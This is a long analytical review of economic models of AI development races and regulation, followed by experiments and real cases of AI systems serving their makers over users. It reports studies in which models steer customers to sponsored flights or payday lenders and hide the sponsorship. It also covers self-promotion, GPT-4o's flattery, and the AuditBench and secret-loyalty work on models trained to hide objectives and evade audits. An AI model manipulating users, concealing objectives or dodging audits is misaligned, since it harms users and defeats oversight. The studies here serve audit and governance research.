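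Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous than knowing nothing. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

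When developers know each other's capabilities, a leading developer with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Publishing audits of each developer's progress might therefore speed up the race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, each can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain.

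The two models differ because each team in the older one makes a single choice, while a firm in the newer one can respond to its rival. AI companies watch each other's releases and change their plans, so the newer model is more realistic on this point. It has only two firms, though, and both know the safety threshold.

In this model, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low. When the hazard is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the leader waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Both equilibria are possible at intermediate hazard levels, which suggests that a regulator might sometimes need only to convince each firm that the other will hold back.

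Other models support rules that bind every developer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a period in which three companies develop AI that speeds up AI research. Each company bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and improves its odds of becoming the market leader. If they race, they finish this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If one company slowed to that pace alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the reduction in risk would be 27% of that under the common limit.

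Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies committed to safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%, but each company would still have as much to gain from speed as before. Adding a common limit on research would lower the chance to 4%.

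Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a similar situation the "suicide region." A fine would have little effect on a company there, since it already races despite expecting a loss.

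### Spending safety on speed

Better safety techniques can also lead developers to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, and an example is a driver who goes faster because she is wearing a seatbelt.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of this effect in AI development, built by Robert Trager and four co-authors. The model is based on a safety-performance tradeoff (SPT), in which each level of safety has a maximum performance that a company can achieve. A breakthrough makes any given system safer, but it also lets companies build more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals. This competition can cancel the entire safety benefit.

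A simpler calculation shows how, even for a single company. Suppose a system with performance $p$ earns the company $p$ if there is no disaster, and the chance of disaster is $kp$. The company chooses $p$ to maximize

$$p\,(1-kp),$$

which gives $p = 1/(2k)$ and a disaster chance of one-half, whatever the value of $k$. If $k$ is 0.1, the company builds a system with performance 5. If researchers halve $k$, it doubles the performance to 10, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

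Now suppose that 10 is the highest performance anyone can reach. If researchers halve $k$ again, the company can't use the improvement to go further, so the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Modeling Cooperation concludes from the full model that small safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. It adds that a safety improvement could increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

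The loss is smaller in Gan's model. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can encourage restraint. Firms that keep to the safety threshold can advance as fast as it rises, so they lose less by waiting when safety research goes well. But racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

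The direction of the effect is uncertain, but none of these models supports the independence claim. In each, technical progress changes how quickly or carelessly companies want to develop AI, and therefore what a regulator has to prevent.

### Where the numbers come from

A race model can show what follows if companies are racing at a given intensity, but it cannot establish how hard real companies are racing. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of competition so that the companies in the model choose the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common limit lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

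A model's assumption about who suffers from an accident also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of when an AI race needs regulation, an accident sets back only the team that ignored safety. This assumption fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe that harms everyone. *Notes on risk compensation* likewise states that its aim is to present the logic clearly, not to argue that it applies in any particular field.

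People may not respond to penalties as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if she won or tied.

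The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely if this risk could reach 90% than if it could reach only 60%, but they found no significant difference. In later, exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were behind. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, predicts that in a race between states, a country that is behind a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

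The experiment gives some reason to doubt that raising a fine will work as neatly as the condition $qF > 5$ implies, but it is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers and accountants to work out what a fine will cost them. The finding about opponents is more useful to a regulator because it suggests that visible compliance by one company could encourage another to comply, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

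### Private regulators and capture

The discussion of fines and limits so far has assumed a regulator with no interests of its own. Real regulators have budgets and careers, and they answer to politicians. They may also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. The government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to secure them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which the government supervises and can strip of their licenses. Private regulators could pay enough to hire good engineers and would have a reason to invent better inspection tools, which would raise $q$.

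The weakness is that the company chooses its regulator. Suppose the fine is 30, and one regulator detects half of harmful purchases while another detects a tenth. Under the strict regulator, the company asks first and earns 2.5 per order. Under the lax one, it buys at once and earns 3.5 after fines. It would therefore pay up to 1 more per order for the lax regulator, and competition between regulators could lower standards. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

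The government can counter this by checking results. It could ask a random sample of shoppers whether they regretted their purchases, and withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients did badly. That would work for boots, since bad purchases are common and a few thousand answers would reveal a lax regulator, but not for rare catastrophes, because even a lax regulator could have years of good results.

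Public regulators can be captured too. The company cares a lot about the rules on commissions, while each shopper loses too little to write to her representative. Inspectors may depend on the company to explain its technology, or hope to work there later. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

A company's support for regulation doesn't show whether it is trying to keep newcomers out. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same company could want both relief from a race and protection from newcomers.

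We can learn more from a rule's costs than from its supporters' motives. Suppose a license review costs 1 million, in the same units as the commissions. A company with 10 million orders pays 0.1 per order. A newcomer with 200,000 orders would pay 5 per order, twice what it would earn per order with an honest assistant, so it does not enter the market.

In most of the race models, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a regulator worried about catastrophe might welcome that barrier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some conditions, and that limiting resources can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives a related warning that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm.

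The shopper has different interests. If the newcomer was the only company planning to sell a neutral assistant by subscription, and the license fee keeps it out of the market, she would have to choose among assistants that all take commissions.

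## Experiments on whether AI models serve their developer or their user

The economic models assume that a company can get its assistant to favor options that earn commissions and that an inspector will catch this at some fixed rate. Researchers have tested both assumptions on real language models. In the advertising experiments, the designer's role is split between two firms. One trains the model, usually to be helpful to users. The other, such as a travel site, offers the model to customers and adds its own instructions in a system prompt, which customers don't normally see.

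### When the company suggests a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as a travel site's booking assistant. The system prompt named sponsoring airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favor them. A customer asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one for little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They chose the sponsors at random each time so that the airlines' reputations would not affect the result.

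Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They responded less consistently to changes in the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%, than to the customer's apparent wealth, so they seem to have been following an implied instruction more than maximizing the site's profit.

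In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but the assistants that raised an alternative concealed its sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship in this one. To protect these customers, a regulator would need a rule about omissions, because a law against false statements would not apply.

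The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one and shows only that "LLMs follow instructions." The second objection accurately describes what the experiment measured. The researchers wrote the instruction, so the results are not evidence that any released product steers its customers. But a company that wants commissions can write the same instruction, and the experiment shows that most models would follow it.

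In the test with the worst result, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, whose short-term, high-cost loans can trap borrowers in debt, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit." All but one of the models tested recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. The exception, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so 0 to 1% of the time. Obedience doesn't fully explain the high rates, because the condition in the prompt gave the models a reason not to mention the lenders.

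Claude's refusals are an example of the built-in limits that would make a system safer under a bad designer. They are evidence against the independence claim, because a regulator has less to do when the developer has already trained the model to refuse. However, the limits were uneven. When a student asked for help with a math problem that the model could solve itself, Claude 4.5 Opus promoted a sponsored study service in 25% of its answers, while GPT-5.1 never did. Larger models also treated users better in some model families and worse in others, so general progress in AI doesn't reliably protect users.

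Wu and colleagues also told the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most moved in the intended direction, though often not all the way. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini increased their rate of sponsored recommendations in nearly every case, often to above 90%, even when they were told to put the customer first. A regulator who read that instruction in the company's files would have misjudged the assistant, so inspectors need to test behavior as well as read prompts.

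Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials of each test per model. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, and OpenAI's models in 53%. In the payday loan test, OpenAI's models promoted a lender in all 200 trials. That count came from a keyword search that would also include warnings against a lender, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings inflated the count by less than 2%.

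The replication also showed how easily an inspector could get such a measurement wrong. The researchers initially gave the grading model too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blanks, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. Another error put the rate of concealed sponsorship at 3%, when the original study had found about 96%. A company and a regulator could therefore reach opposite verdicts while believing they had run the same test, so a rule based on such a test would have to specify the code as well as the question.

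Customers could protect themselves surprisingly well by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations to 1% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. But a customer has to know to ask, and the table helps only if it includes the better option. It wouldn't help the shopper in the earlier example, where the assistant shows only the pair of boots that pays a commission.

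### What shoppers notice

The flight studies had no human customers, so they don't show whether an assistant's sales talk changes what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 frequent readers of e-books and let each choose a book from a real catalog. They marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and assigned each participant to one of five versions of the shop. In the chat versions, one of five leading models served as the assistant.

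| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, with orders to persuade, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

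The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, placement alone had little effect on choices, while persuasion had a large effect.

The result for labels counts against the coverage claim, because disclosure is among the easiest rules to write and enforce. The warning and labels together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion hurt the sponsor more, removing about half of the gain over random picking. A company that feared an audit might still accept that loss to be harder to catch.

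The five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded. So although Claude was relatively reluctant to recommend an overpriced flight when given a hint, that reluctance may not extend to a direct order to sell an ordinary book. The two situations differ in how firm the instruction is and how obvious the harm is, and neither study tests these factors separately.

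The book experiment measured influence on participants' choices rather than harm to them. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and participants in every version were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar. About a third of participants initially kept their book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions, but most of those who had kept their book still did. As for realism, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the documented advertising in AI products as clearly labeled sponsored units, which resemble the placement versions more than an assistant instructed to persuade.

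### Favoring the maker without being asked

In these experiments, the models had an instruction to promote something, and a regulator could have demanded to see it. It's harder to know what to do about a model that favors its maker without such an instruction.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulation, including brand bias, in which a model makes its own maker or product look better than its rivals. The rate of brand bias averaged 29% and ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. The test can't show that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products," as the abstract states, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behavior, took one answer to each, and couldn't see how the companies had trained the models. The models are now old. Three of them also graded the answers,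 and one of these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated brand bias in its own model family more leniently than the other two did.

Newer studies mostly find smaller or mixed effects. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for various uses, then compared the rankings with benchmark scores. All three companies' models placed their own company's products about 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to moving them up one place in every fifth ranking. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied the company named in the question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3% higher when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

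The effect was much larger when coding agents chose which company's software kit to build with. According to *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude used Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always used OpenAI's. When the researchers told the agents that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude didn't. The agents may have seen more examples of their maker's kit in training, which could explain their original choices but does less to explain why Claude ignored the advice.

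Some of this bias may arise without anyone intending it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity that researchers had just assigned to them. If that holds more widely, a model could favor its maker just because it knows who its maker is. A rule that punished companies for intending the bias would not cover such a case, just as inspectors can't tell the two versions of Korinek and Balwit's Mark apart by examining his system. A limit on measured bias would apply whatever the cause.

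### Finding an objective that the designer has hidden

To test whether a model's secret objective can be detected, researchers train a model to have one and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier contests. In the first, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. In the second, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. That paper cautions that ten models and one investigating team aren't enough to establish a detection rate.

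AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the contest many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was also trained not to confess to it. Several behaviors resemble what a self-interested designer might want, such as subtle self-promotion or giving only positive feedback to researchers at one company. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

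With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Success rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal workings helped with some models but never matched this result. An investigator could have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. A regulator with access to a model's internals therefore also needs people or software that can interpret them, although a stronger investigator might have done better.

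The investigator reliably found self-promotion just by talking to the models, because it showed up in ordinary answers. It rarely found the special treatment of one company's researchers without extra help, because only those researchers would have seen it. An assistant that pushes commission-earning products on every shopper is like the self-promotion case, while one that pushes them only on shoppers who are unlikely to complain is closer to the special treatment case and is also more profitable when there is a fine.

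These figures can be roughly compared with the licensing example, in which a reviewer had to catch just over half of biased assistants, or more than 10 in 11 if the company could cheaply apply again. The best tool exceeds the first threshold but falls far short of the second. Even this comparison is too favorable to the reviewer, because the investigator knew there was something to find in every model. A real reviewer would also have to avoid rejecting unbiased assistants.

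The investigator's results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then received a stronger kind of training against confessing, which penalized answers that gave them away. That training used a method other researchers had developed to align models with human preferences. This is fairly direct evidence against the independence claim, since a tool from technical alignment made the governance of designers harder. Alignment research also produced the auditing tools, which make inspection easier.

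In a more extreme case, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favor a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing until they learned whom the models favored, and little even then. Checking samples of the training data worked better, though it was less precise when planted examples made up a smaller share of the data.

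An inspector of the shopping company has an advantage over those auditors because she can guess whom a biased assistant would serve. She would also learn more from documents than from questioning the assistant. If the company put its preference in a system prompt, as in the flight experiments, she can read it. If the company trained the preference in, she is more likely to find evidence of it in the training data. The coverage claim is therefore considerably more plausible for a regulator that can legally demand these records than for one that can only test the finished product.

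### Whether these models test the framework

A defender of assistance games can reply that none of these models was trained by solving one. Their developers typically trained them to predict text and then adjusted them using human ratings or written principles. The theorems rely on a model tracking its uncertainty about what a customer wants, and nothing in this training requires that. The reply fully defends the scope claim, but it also means that Claude's refusals are not evidence for the theorems, just as the flight results are not evidence against them.

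The reply doesn't show that an assistance-game assistant would have treated customers better. To analyze their results, Wu and colleagues modeled a chatbot as maximizing a weighted sum of the customer's payoff and the company's. An assistance game in which the designer gives the commission a weight of $w$ has the same form. Suppose one flight costs 600 and pays no commission, while an equally good one costs 1,100 and pays 220. A customer who accepts the second flight loses 500, so the assistant recommends it whenever $220w$ is more than 500, or $w$ is above about 2.3. With $w$ at 1, the assistant would always recommend the cheaper flight, which is better than most of the real models managed, but with $w$ at 3 it never would. The assistance game would make the assistant more consistent, but the company would still decide whom it favors by choosing $w$.

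The reply is somewhat stronger for hidden objectives. The developer of an assistance game has to specify a payoff. In the chatbot version that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, the payoff would consist of task descriptions and instructions to a judge. A regulator could demand both, and they might be easier to read than the thousands of conversations used to train an ordinary chatbot. But the company could file one payoff and train on another. An inspector who suspected this would have only the trained network to examine, and would face much the same difficulties as the auditors of today's models.

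The Minecraft assistant would allow a direct test. Researchers could secretly give the assistant a small bonus for placing one type of block and see whether players noticed the difference in their houses. They could then ask auditors to find the bonus, giving some the scoring code and others only the finished assistant.

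## Deployed systems and companies: when designers' interests diverged from users'

Experiments can show that a model will steer customers when a company tells it to, but not how often companies do this. Evidence of that has to come from products already in use, and it is skewed because the public learns only about the cases someone notices. Suppose 100 products work against their users, 20 blatantly and 80 subtly, and outsiders discover 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. They would know of 18 blatant cases and 8 subtle ones, and might conclude that most such products are easy to catch. Documented cases can therefore show some of the ways companies' interests diverge from users', but not how common each is. Outsiders also usually have to infer a company's motives from its statements and how it makes money.

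### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

The best-measured case is Twitter, now called X. Its default feed ranked tweets by how likely each user was to engage with them. In April 2023 the ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer.

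Russell told the Senate in 2023 that the platforms' secrecy prevented large experiments, but researchers can get around some of that secrecy with users' help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

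The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. A positive number means the rating was higher for the ranked feed.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
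| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The last two rows show that users also liked it very slightly better overall than the chronological feed, but were less likely to want the political tweets it chose. Twitter's interests and theirs therefore mostly coincided, as the shopper's and the company's do when good boots earn a commission, but diverged on politics.

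Twitter was treating any engagement as a sign that the user wanted more. Better preference learning could serve each user more faithfully, but it might do little for the people attacked in the tweets that user sees. Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative feed by reordering each person's roughly 20 tweets according to what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

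The audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also can't show lasting harm. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other party. In a preprint of the audit, Milli and colleagues (2023) name Russell's research center at Berkeley as their funder, and Anca Dragan co-wrote both the audit and the founding paper on assistance games. The best evidence of a gap between designers' and users' interests therefore comes partly from people who developed the framework. This is no reason to distrust the numbers, since the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data.

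Twitter gave users a partial way out of its ranked feed by letting them switch to the chronological one. In late 2024, the ranking apparently still departed from what users valued. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in the posts that X promoted to them. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for the values X promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

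Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People often reply to argue, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like." Democrats in the study liked posts that matched their values but tended to reply to posts that didn't. This explanation still needs a proper test, because only 149 participants supplied usable data on their own engagement. If it is right, one number in the ranking formula accounts for part of the gap. As with Korinek and Balwit's Mark, the ranking alone doesn't show whether X keeps that number because arguments hold people's attention or because nobody there has asked what users think of the result.

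Closing the gap might not cost a platform much. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes another, in which researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. An algorithm that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But neither likes nor enjoyment measures how much advertising revenue a platform would lose. A modest rule might be enough if the loss is small, but a large loss would give the company a reason to fight or evade the rule.

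### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

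OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that score answers for different qualities, such as accuracy or safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share $w$ of the total score, the honest answer scores $1 - 0.5w$ overall and the flattering one $0.4 + 0.5w$. Training favors honesty when $w$ is below 0.6 and flattery when it is above. An engineer could therefore make training favor flattery instead of honesty by raising $w$ from 0.55 to 0.65, which would seem like a small adjustment.

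ChatGPT's users wanted sound advice, but many also liked being flattered. Before releasing an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI tried it with a small group of users, who seemed to prefer it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and none of the formal tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this "the wrong call." In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

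The technical half of this case supports the research on assistance games. A system that treats a thumbs-up as weak evidence of what someone wants has less incentive to flatter than one that treats it as the goal. The training that Laidlaw and colleagues propose for chatbots would also weaken that incentive. Releasing the update was a different kind of mistake, because people with the authority to stop it had both a warning and favorable numbers, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a chatbot that users liked, though nothing in its account suggests that anyone set out to exploit them.

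OpenAI closed this gap within days, without a regulator's intervention. The flattery was so obvious that users complained publicly. A milder version might have kept earning users' approval, as the released version had in the trial. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such behavior even when the metrics are good, but it decides for itself whether it has kept that promise.

### Edits to Grok's instructions

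Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts publicly on X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic." The company said the change violated its policies and core values.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the May edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust around the time of the May edit, and that xAI didn't clarify whether the edit was the cause. xAI later reversed other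 prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers.

If xAI's account of May 14 is accurate, the company and its users wanted the same thing, but for a few hours one person at the company decided what Grok would serve. Outsiders can't easily check this account because xAI attributed the incident to a change without naming who made it. Either way, the case shows that it can be misleading to treat a company as one designer with one motive. A regulator who had confirmed that xAI's management meant well would have learned little about who could edit the prompt.

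People noticed the gap because Grok posts in public and its answers were often irrelevant to the question. They would be unlikely to notice an edit that made a shopping assistant praise one brand slightly more.

The company responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders inspect them, and it takes less effort than most of the remedies discussed so far. But it helps only if the published prompt is the one in use, and it doesn't reveal preferences that a company trains into the model.

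### Advertising in ChatGPT

The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. It also cites an estimate that only about 5% of users paid for the service, which leaves the company to cover the cost of serving the rest.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements for American adults on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its \$8-a-month subscription. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's principles for advertising. Ads would be labeled, appear separately from answers, and not influence them. Advertisers would not see conversations. OpenAI would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. In the example of the shopper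 with the winter boots, these promises amount to giving the commission a weight of zero.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. In March, OpenAI said it had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish those measures. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, a Reuters report from October, puts the ad business at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, with annualized revenue that had reached \$1 billion in August.

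No evidence has emerged that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a survey of AI advertising products, found no publicly documented system that lets advertisers bid to insert text into an answer. OpenAI has a growing reason to diverge from its users' interests, but this shouldn't count as a case of harm like the others.

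Critics doubt that the separation will last. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, warns that people have confided medical fears and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, and that using this record for advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation. She does not object to advertising as such, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't check whether OpenAI has tilted an answer, because they have no access to its training data or methods.

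Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the ad rules between March and August, including permission for some health and finance advertisers. Allowing these advertisers doesn't break the January promises, which concerned where ads could appear, not who could buy them. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, reports that a test by 404 Media found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers and aim ads at the matching accounts if more than 25,000 match. Advertisers don't learn which users matched. Users who turn off personalization still see ads based on their current conversation, which may surprise those who thought they had opted out.

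The strongest reason to expect pressure on ChatGPT's answers is that the separate ads apparently don't work very well. Marketing researchers Christian Schulze and Maximilian Kaiser found that advertisers earned \$0.52 in sales per dollar spent on ChatGPT ads, compared with \$3.40 for Google search ads. According to *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, an article about the study in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 82% of the 102 advertisers that shared revenue data recorded no purchases from the ads. ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations led to sales much more often.

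A free user costs OpenAI about \$5 a year and should bring in about \$1 from ads, according to company figures cited in the same account. Schulze and Kaiser conclude that OpenAI could earn more by working ads into the answers, but that people might then stop trusting the answers. The risk of losing this trust is OpenAI's main commercial reason to keep its promise. It protects users only as long as they would notice a change, and the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that many wouldn't.

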